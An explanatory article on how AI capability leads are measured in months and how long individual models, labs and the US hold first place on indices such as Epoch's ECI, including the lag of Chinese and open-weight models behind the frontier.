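# How long capability leads last between AI labs and between countries

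## What is a capability lead, and how is it measured in months?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new flagship models several times a year. The companies and outside testers score each new model on standard sets of problems, and the company whose model scores highest has the current capability lead. Countries can also have a lead, for example if the best American model scores higher than the best Chinese one. People usually give a lead in months, because readers who don't know the tests can still understand "eight months behind". They calculate the number of months from test scores and release dates, and there is more than one sensible way to do it.

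On 9 November 2026, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 took first place from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among three models compared here on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%. GPT-6 Astra had 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Gemini 4 Carbon kept first place on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 53.9% against 51.4% for Fable 5.2.

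Benchmarks such as FrontierSWE and AutomationBench are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same scale and date, such as the 4.4 percentage points between Fable 5.2 and Astra on FrontierSWE. The frontier is the highest score that any publicly scored model has reached up to a given date, so it never falls. A lead is the amount by which the best model of one lab or country exceeds the best of another, measured in score or in months. Lag is how many months earlier the frontier was at the follower's current score. Tenure is how long a lab or country holds first place on a stated measure without interruption, and a lead change is when another takes first place.

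### Model, lab and country

The leader may be a model, a lab or a country, and how long they stay ahead differs enormously. One example of a model's lead comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, and the news site ProPakistani reported that it had taken first place on ECI from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 to 160. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, so that model had led for 47 days.

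OpenAI itself held first place for much longer, 180 days. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, it overtook Google on 11 December 2025 with GPT-5.2 Pro and then beat its own record three times before June. The American lead did not end when OpenAI's did, since both companies are American, and Epoch AI finds that US developers have made every model at the ECI frontier since 2023. The median lead since early 2024 is about seven weeks in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, but that figure is for individual models and would be badly wrong for countries.

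Measuring a lead also requires a rule for ties. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first place with 53 points on the index run by the firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Whether the tie ended Fable 5.1's time in the lead depends on whether a shared first place counts as leading.

### How many benchmarks become one scale

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over more than a couple of years. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark is useful for one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top. In its data, GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on a mock competition exam called OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5, in August 2025, scored 91% on the mock exam and 27% on the much harder FrontierMath. GPT-4's GSM8K score left only eight points for improvement, far too few to show how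 much better GPT-5 is. FrontierMath is too hard to measure the gap, because even models slightly stronger than GPT-4 score about zero on it.

Examiners have long had the same problem with students who sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory (IRT), estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from right and wrong answers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that publishes evaluations of Chinese models, applies the simplest version to AI. In its assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the formula

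p = σ(θ − δ)

where p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When ability equals difficulty, the difference is zero and the model succeeds half the time. One unit more ability raises that to 73%, two units to 88%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. The version has "one parameter" because difficulty is the only thing that distinguishes one task from another.

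Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so the evaluator estimates them from a grid of results with a row for each model and a column for each task. The estimates are the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded results most probable. A task is rated hard if only strong models solve it, and a model is rated strong if it solves hard tasks. These ratings depend on each other, but the evaluator can solve for them together, much as with simultaneous equations, because the grid has many more cells than there are unknowns.

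The formula uses only the difference between ability θ and difficulty δ, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction. The evaluator has to choose the zero point and the size of a unit. CAISI chose units in which 200 points triple the odds of success. It scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3 to the power 2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

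Epoch's index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), works with scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and it adds a slope. The version in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = σ(α[C − D])

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores climb as capability passes difficulty. Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, both at 145.4:

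| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A five-point lead on ECI corresponds to 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 10 on WeirdML, so the same lead would look much larger in a headline about ARC-AGI than in one about WeirdML.

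Models that took more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together. Suppose that model X took only an easy test, model Z took only a hard test, and model Y took both. For simplicity, suppose also that both tests have a slope of 0.1. X scores 50% on the easy test and Y scores 88%, which puts Y 20 points above X. On the hard test Y scores 27%, which puts that test's difficulty 10 points above Y. Z scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty. Z is therefore 30 points above X, though the two never answered a common question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* lists the ability to make such comparisons among the index's main advantages.

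The comparison of X and Z depends on the reliability of Y's two scores. If Y's developer had trained it on material close to the hard test, the test would look easier than it is and Z would be rated too low. Epoch guards against this mainly by using many bridges. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, the range in which a score is informative. The calculation uses no release dates, company names or amounts of computing power, so any steady rise over time comes from the benchmark scores. Epoch also publishes indices for single fields, such as the Cyber-ECI, which uses only cyber benchmarks, many of them not in the general index, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

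To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. All other scores are estimates, and Epoch warns that they may shift when it adds data, even for models with no new results of their own. These shifts can change which model is ahead when scores are close. For the June 2026 lead change, the first reports put Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, an Epoch table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, and Epoch's 1 September data put Fable 5 ahead again, by 162.48 to 161.71. The 90% intervals in the September data overlap almost entirely, running from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. A lead change this small should be marked as uncertain, as should the lengths of the leads before and after it.

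Epoch treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon when the index launched. METR, a research group, measures this horizon as the length of task that a model can complete. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The objection seems right, and it affects one way of computing a lead in months much more than the other.

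### Two ways to get months

Matched-model lag is the number of months since the release of the first frontier model that scored at least as high as the follower does now. For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

Trend lag is the score gap divided by the rate at which the frontier rises. It is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current score if it improved at the frontier's usual pace. To estimate the rate, Epoch fits a straight line through the scores of the 13 models that set a new record on release between September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, and June 2026. The line rises 14 ECI points a year.

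A hypothetical follower that scored exactly 150 on 22 April 2026 would have a matched-model lag of 258 days, or 8.5 months, because GPT-5 brought the frontier to 150 on 7 August 2025. The best model on 22 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.9. At 14 points a year, the 7.9-point gap gives a trend lag of 0.56 of a year, or 6.8 months. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

| | 22 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
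|---|---|---|
| Best model | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.9 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 |
| Score gap to the follower | 7.9 points | 11.3 points |
| Trend lag | 6.8 months | 9.7 months |
| Matched-model lag | 8.5 months | 8.5 months |

The trend lag grew by almost three months overnight, while the matched-model lag grew by a day. The trend lag jumped because it is calculated from the latest record holder, and frontier releases raise the record in sudden steps. The follower had not changed, and it had not lost three months of progress in any ordinary sense.

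Reading the leader's position off the fitted line gives a steadier figure. On Epoch's line, the frontier passed 150 around 5 August 2025 and stood at 160.1 on 23 April 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro lay below the line and GPT-5.5 Pro above it, which is why the trend lag jumped from one side to the other. Measured along the line, the follower was about 8.5 months behind on both days, which agrees with the matched-model figure. However, Epoch fitted this line using models released up to June, so nobody could have drawn quite the same line in April.

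Matched-model lag can also change greatly with a small change in the follower's score. Had the invented follower scored 150.5 instead of 150, it would have been above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which Epoch scored at 150.48. The earliest model to match it would then have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, and its lag would have been 5.1 months instead of 8.5. The trend lag would have moved only from 6.8 to 6.4 months. Half a point is far smaller than the uncertainty in almost any model's score, so a matched-model lag needs a range, found by repeating the lookup at the top and bottom of the follower's score interval.

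The two figures differ most when the top score stops rising. GPT-4 stayed at the top of ECI for roughly a year after March 2023. A rival that came within a tenth of a point of it in January 2024 would have had a matched-model lag of ten months and a trend lag of about a week. Both would have been correct, because the first measures how much later the rival arrived and the second measures how far its score still had to rise.

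The rate of progress used to convert a score gap into a trend lag is also an estimate, and it has changed. Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to February 2025 rises by 6 points a year. At that rate, the follower's gap of 7.9 points would equal almost 16 months instead of under seven. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models. Equal score gaps in 2023 and 2026 therefore represent very different lengths of time, even if a point means the same thing throughout.

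The objection about intervals applies to trend lag, because trend lag divides one distance on the scale by another. Matched-model lag needs little more than the order of the models, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* accepts that the order of models on benchmarks roughly matches their order in real ability. Matched-model lag is therefore the sounder measure of how late a follower is. Trend lag is more useful to someone who wants to know how far the follower still has to go, provided that the rate is stated alongside it.

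It is not always clear how a published lead was calculated. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had trailed closed models since January 2026 by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. Converting the 8 points at 14 points a year gives almost seven months, about three-quarters longer than the lag in the title.

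### The sawtooth

A matched-model lag grows by one month every month until the follower releases a better model. The invented follower was 8.5 months behind GPT-5's release date on 22 April 2026. With no new model, it would be 11.5 months behind by 22 July, whatever the leading labs had done in the meantime. When the follower releases a model strong enough to match a later frontier model, the lag drops at once. A plot of the lag over time therefore has a sawtooth shape, with slow climbs and sudden drops.

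A follower's lag is smallest on the days it releases a model, which are also the days when journalists and analysts are most likely to calculate it. If a follower releases a model every six months, and each one matches the frontier of 8.5 months earlier, its lag grows from 8.5 months at release to 14.5 months just before the next release, and averages 11.5 months. With regular releases, the average lag equals the release-day lag plus half the interval between releases, so a lab with the same release-day lag that releases every three months averages 10 months behind.

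Irregular releases lengthen the average lag, because long waits take up more of the calendar than short ones. A follower that alternates between waits of three and nine months also releases every six months on average, but its lag averages 12.25 months instead of 11.5. This effect must account for part of the spread in real figures. Epoch's comparison of American and Chinese models since 2023 gives an average lag of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

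CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after the model came out. Its comparison with GPT-5 put DeepSeek eight months behind the frontier, which is a fair estimate for that week. But it would be a mistake to treat eight months as DeepSeek's typical lag over the year, because the lag is smallest just after a release and grows until the next one.

Trend lag follows a different sawtooth pattern. It stays flat between releases, jumps when the leader releases a model, and drops when the follower does. A figure from the day after a big American release will be near the top of the range, and one from the day after a big Chinese release will be near the bottom, so neither summarizes the year well.

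### Models that the public scores leave out

All of these calculations need a public score and a date, and either can be missing or late. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and has no ECI for it. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic restricts Mythos to organisations that pass a verification programme, while Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The earlier Mythos 5 was not open to the public either, and outsiders could not evaluate it independently, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

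When the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version, stopped a request, an evaluator could let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis recorded this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. The resulting score is fair for the product that customers could buy, but it probably slightly understates the capability of what Anthropic had built.

The measured length of a lead also depends on which dates are used. Epoch's table gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. A follower that matched o3 would be almost four months further behind if the lead were counted from the earlier date. The release date is better for measuring what people could use, while the date of the first announcement is closer to when the lab had the capability.

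A public lag is the time between two labs' releases. To estimate the lag between when they built their models, add the time the leader held its model back before release and subtract the time the follower held back its own. If the leader waited three months and the follower one, a public lag of 8.5 months would mean a real lag of 10.5. Outsiders seldom know how long either lab waited.

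## How long does one model or one lab stay in first place?

A model that sets a new record on Epoch's index, ECI, usually keeps first place for about seven weeks. A lab usually keeps first place longer, because its next model can beat its own record. The median lab lead between March 2023 and June 2026 was twelve weeks, but most leads were either much shorter or much longer. OpenAI usually led for about six months or more at a time, while its rivals' leads lasted between three and twelve weeks.

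### Models

The seven-week figure comes from a study by Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee, announced in *The Epoch Brief* on 8 July 2026. For each model from GPT-4 onward that outscored all earlier models, even slightly, Lee counted the days until the next such model came out. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next-longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the 17 models that took first place between February 2024 and June 2026 kept it for 100 days.

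The Decoder took the result to mean that GPT-4 was an outlier at launch and that competition has become much fiercer since. Both seem right. When GPT-4 came out with a score of 126.2, Epoch's linear trend for record-setting non-reasoning models was at about 123, and it didn't reach 126.2 until around 11 September 2023. GPT-4 was therefore about six months ahead of the trend, which accounts for half of its year in first place. It held the lead for the other half because its successors were slow to arrive. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points and was 2.7 points below the trend.

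The index has no public scores for models from before 2023, so earlier models may have had equally long leads. Epoch thinks this unlikely, but its scores for those models are provisional and very uncertain.

### Labs

The table below lists the record holders in Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026. Brackets show 90% intervals, except for the two fixed scores. Days in first place are calculated from the release dates.

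| Released | Model | Lab | ECI | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 352 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | 40 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 (fixed) | 84 |
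| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | 96 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 98 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | 22 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 55 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 (146.0–151.3) | 58 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 (fixed) | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 42 |
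| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | 28 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 49 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 47 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | unfinished in these data |

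In eight of the 17 lead changes, OpenAI overtook itself. The other nine moved first place from one lab to another, and they divide the period from 14 March 2023 to 9 June 2026 into nine completed lab tenures. These are also arithmetic on Epoch's dates:

| Lab | Tenures in days, in order | Total days | Share of all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 352, 72, 194, 216, 180 | 1,014 | 86% |
| Anthropic | 40, 84 | 124 | 10% |
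| Google | 22, 23 | 45 | 4% |

The nine tenures had a median length of 84 days and a mean of 131. But because the long tenures cover most of the days, the tenure under way on a randomly picked day lasted 216 days on average.

Only OpenAI extended a lead by releasing a stronger model before a rival caught up, while Anthropic and Google each lost first place before releasing anything better. OpenAI held first place for 216 days in a row in 2025 with four models, none of which led for more than 61 days. The difference between seven weeks for a model and six months for OpenAI is therefore mostly due to how often OpenAI released a stronger model.

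Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. In the scores that Epoch published with the July study, both models beat the previous record of 154.72, Opus 4.6 with 155.55 and GPT-5.3 Codex with 155.85. Epoch's count of 17 leaders probably includes Opus 4.6, but its lead is zero when measured in whole days. Counting it as a lead change would split OpenAI's last tenure into two of 56 and 124 days and lower the median lab tenure from 84 days to 72.

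In the September data, Opus 4.6 scores 0.09 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, so it never takes first place. This matches ProPakistani's report that Fable 5 gave Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By that count, Anthropic had gone 635 days without first place before Fable 5.

Epoch's figure of 98 days for o1 implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro was released on 25 March 2025, the date in the table above, but the September data give 31 March. The later date would lengthen o1's lead to 104 days and shorten Google's to 16.

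### Today's leader and the leader six months later

If leads are durable, the lab in first place today is likely to be in first place six months from now. In the table of tenures, the same lab led on both a given date and 180 days later in 697 of 1,003 cases, or 69%. The starting dates run from 14 March 2023 to 10 December 2025, the period for which the leader 180 days later was known by 9 June 2026.

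That sounds high, but OpenAI led so often that a fair amount of agreement would occur by chance. Over these dates OpenAI led 83.2% of the time, Anthropic 12.4% and Google 4.5%, and the shares 180 days later were the same. Suppose that someone drew the later leader at random in those proportions, without looking at who led today. The two leaders would match with probability 0.832² + 0.124² + 0.045², which is about 71%. (Using the shares for the whole period, including OpenAI's 86%, would give 75%.)

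The same calculation at shorter intervals shows when today's leader stops being informative:

| Days ahead | Same lab leads | Expected from shares alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 82% | 74% |
| 90 | 72% | 73% |
| 180 | 69% | 71% |

Knowing the current leader helps a little in predicting who will lead a month later. By three months, it adds nothing to knowing who usually leads. The small shortfalls at 90 and 180 days aren't evidence that leading is a disadvantage, because the thousand overlapping dates cover only nine tenures in first place. The result doesn't depend on GPT-4's long lead, since starting the test on 29 February 2024 gives 70% agreement at 180 days, against 68% expected.

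Whichever lab was in first place, OpenAI usually led 180 days later. It did so on 82% of the dates when it was already leading and on 153 of the 169 dates (91%) when Anthropic or Google led. On the other 16 dates, Anthropic led with Claude 3 Opus, lost the lead, and was back in first place 180 days later with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI lost first place four times before June 2026 and regained it within 84 days each time.

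A forecaster who always named OpenAI would have been right on 83% of the dates, compared with 69% for one who always named the current leader. The higher score is partly hindsight, because nobody in March 2023 could know that OpenAI would lead for most of the next three years. Still, it suggests that a lab's record over several years deserves more weight than its current position, at least while the conditions behind that record last.

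### Lead changes inside the error bars

All these tenures are based on Epoch's central estimates, without accounting for their uncertainty. In the September data, the 90% intervals of the old and new leader overlap at 15 of the 17 lead changes. The two exceptions are o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December 2024, which each raised the record by about six points. The median gain over all 17 changes was only two points. Only one of the nine changes between labs had intervals that did not overlap, when OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead from Anthropic.

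One model can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. If the errors in Epoch's estimates are independent and roughly normally distributed, the intervals imply a 91% chance that GPT-5.5 Pro was better than GPT-5.4 Pro, about a 61% chance that Fable 5 was better than GPT-5.5 Pro, and a 54% chance that Claude 3 Opus was better than GPT-4. These figures are only a rough guide, because many of the models were tested on the same benchmarks and their errors are probably not fully independent.

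The end of GPT-4's lead is one of the least certain events in the table. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023, which Epoch dates to 25 January 2024, scored only 0.2 points below GPT-4. If it had scored just above GPT-4, GPT-4's lead would have lasted 317 days instead of 352. OpenAI's time in first place would have stayed the same, which is one advantage of measuring leads by lab.

Under a much stricter rule, a model takes first place only if the bottom of its interval is above the top of the old leader's. On the September data, GPT-4 then stays in first place for 548 days, until o1-mini. The next five leaders last 96, 120, 113, 103 and 107 days, and GPT-5.4 Pro takes the lead on 5 March 2026 and is still first at the end of August. The median lead after GPT-4 is 107 days, compared with 48 under the ordinary rule. OpenAI's first period in the lead lasts 980 days, until Gemini 3 Pro in November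 2025, and Anthropic never leads.

This rule is too strict, since it doesn't count GPT-5.5 Pro as passing GPT-5.4 Pro even though there was a 91% chance that GPT-5.5 Pro was better. Epoch AI expects counting only statistically significant changes to lengthen several leads "moderately". Seven weeks is therefore best read as the time between nominal records. Lead changes that most observers could be confident about have come less often, perhaps every two to three months.

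Epoch's recalculations of old scores have also changed who led in earlier years. In an older edition of the index, from Epoch AI's work on the acceleration of progress, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, well below Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0. The September data put GPT-5.2 slightly ahead, by 153.3 to 153.1, and GPT-5.2 Pro further ahead. Google's lead therefore lasts only 23 days in the current table, whereas GPT-5.2 does not end it in the older edition.

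### Since June 2026

No model released in July or August set a record in the September data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, came closest to Fable 5's score of 162.5 with 161.6, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 161.1.

Two models set new records within days of each other in September. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra first on ECI with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. By these dates, Fable 5.1 led for two days, and Anthropic led for 86 days, from 9 June to 3 September. OpenAI at first gave Astra only to selected customers, so counting from general availability would make Anthropic's lead slightly longer.

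Anthropic's 86-day lead depends on the uncertain lead change in June, which rests on a fraction of a point on the index. The July edition of the scores kept GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Fable 5. By those scores, OpenAI's lead would have lasted until Fable 5.1 came out, for a total of 264 days instead of 180. Anthropic's would have lasted two days, its shortest, instead of 86, one of its longest.

In November 2026, all three leading American labs released new flagships within ten days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) ranks those two models as the top two on ECI but doesn't say which is first. Every earlier model ranks below both, so Fable 5.2 must have taken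 first place when it came out.

OpenAI held first place with GPT-6 Astra for at most 67 days, or less if a rival temporarily passed it in the autumn. Whether Anthropic kept the lead depends on the order of the top two models. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher, Anthropic lost first place after eight days.

Adding the 86-day and 67-day tenures to the nine earlier ones leaves the median at 84 days and lowers the mean to 121. OpenAI's share of days in first place falls from 86% to 81%. The 180-day test, extended to 9 November, gives 66% agreement against 69% expected, so the conclusion about persistence holds. OpenAI has still regained every lead it lost before November, although its last two tenures were shorter than its 216-day tenure in 2025.

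### Other rankings

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, different labs led different tests. The release ended Google's lead on a test of knowledge and hallucination, where Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by seven points. It also ended the lead that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro held on ECI. On a test of real-world work tasks, it extended Anthropic's own lead, previously held by Claude Opus 4.8.

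First place has also changed quickly on the overall index run by Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in early September, when Astra was two points ahead on ECI. By November a Google model had led. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Fable 5.2 then passed Gemini 4 Carbon and took first place with a score of 65. These changes span about ten weeks, which is too short a period for a median tenure comparable with Epoch's.

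The result there also depends on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The maximum setting may be too expensive for some customers, and a lead can disappear at lower ones. The blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led at its maximum setting in late November, but the top models were tied at 62 at the next setting down.

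Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported on 26 November, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. But they judged it bad at software engineering. Lee had found a similar weakness in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A lab can lead overall while a rival leads in the field that a particular customer cares about.

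OpenAI also claimed first place for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, by 5.5 percentage points over Fable 5.2. The two scores are not fully comparable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

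## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese and open-weight models?

First place on ECI has passed from one lab to another at least 11 times since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and all of those labs were American. The best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025. In most estimates from late 2026, the gap is between three and seven months, depending on the index and on how recently a Chinese lab had released a strong model. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so they trail by a similar amount.

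American models still led in early December 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on ECI after the November releases. By 3 December, American models had held first place on ECI for about 1,360 days, almost four times as long as the longest lead of any one lab. Fable 5.2 also led a ranking that the engineer Sebastian Raschka keeps using a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December it had 368 points, against 337 for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

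The American lead in overall scores is unbroken, but Chinese models have come first on individual tests. In July 2026 an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, beat every American model on a test of web-page design and shared the top level with Claude Fable 5 on a test of writing fast code for AI chips, as the blogger scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

### Seven months on average

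Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. It used the models that set a national record on ECI. For each day, it counted how long ago the American frontier had been at the level of the best Chinese score, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. It left out the first model from each country, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because better models probably existed before its data begin.

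The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4. Epoch AI identified the model as DeepSeek-V2 in an earlier study, with a score of 125 against GPT-4's 126. The lag was so long mainly because the American frontier had hardly advanced since GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released the same month as DeepSeek-V2, was only about three points ahead of it.

At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, matched American models that were eight or nine months old but scored almost nine points below Gemini 3 Pro. China's lag in months had shortened since May 2024, while its gap in points had widened. China had been much closer to the frontier in score when its lag was at its longest.

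Epoch doesn't name the releases that produced the four-month minimum, but its scores suggest two candidates. DeepSeek R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored above OpenAI's o1-mini, which was then 130 days old. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scored above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had announced exactly four months earlier. Both lags are about four months, counting from the strongest American record holder that each Chinese model outscored. Epoch's 14-month figure for GPT-4 is consistent with this method.

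Matched-model lag, as defined earlier, is measured from the release of the next-higher-scoring American model, so it gives smaller numbers. R1 scored below o1, which had come out only 34 days earlier, so its lag by this measure was 34 days. R1's actual capability was between those of o1-mini and o1, but there were too few American releases between them to tell from the scores whether its lag was closer to one month or four.

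### Open-weight models

The best open-weight model has sometimes been American. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 128 on ECI, while the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130. Epoch AI considered the difference too small to count, so by its measure open models had caught up. They stayed level for 51 days, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The comparison between the United States and China does not show this because Llama counts as an American model.

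Since then Chinese labs have led in open-weight models. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 139.6, well below the 145.3 that Qwen3-235B Thinking had reached less than two weeks earlier. In the first half of 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

Epoch has measured the lag of open-weight models twice, with somewhat different rules:

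| | US–China | Open–closed, 2025 study | Open–closed, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to December 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 |
| Average lag | 7 months | 3 months (3.5 before rounding) | 4 months |
| Average score gap | not given | 7 points | 8 points |
| The follower counts as level if | it is within one point | the difference is not statistically significant | it has at least a 5% chance of being better |

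The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind, because the 90% interval for the earlier figure, 1.1 to 5.3 months, includes the later one. Epoch also thought its 2025 figure for the latest gap was probably too large, because it had too few test results to score some newer open models, including gpt-oss-120b.

The estimated lag depends more on the rule for ties than on the year. In its 2026 study, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every score each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous, because an open model can count as level with a closed model that is probably better. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

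The open–closed studies leave out strong Chinese models that nobody can download, such as Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offers only through its own service. The US–China study includes those models, though not American and European open ones, and is the better guide to what Chinese labs can build. The open–closed studies are more useful for judging what anyone with enough hardware can run without a developer's permission.

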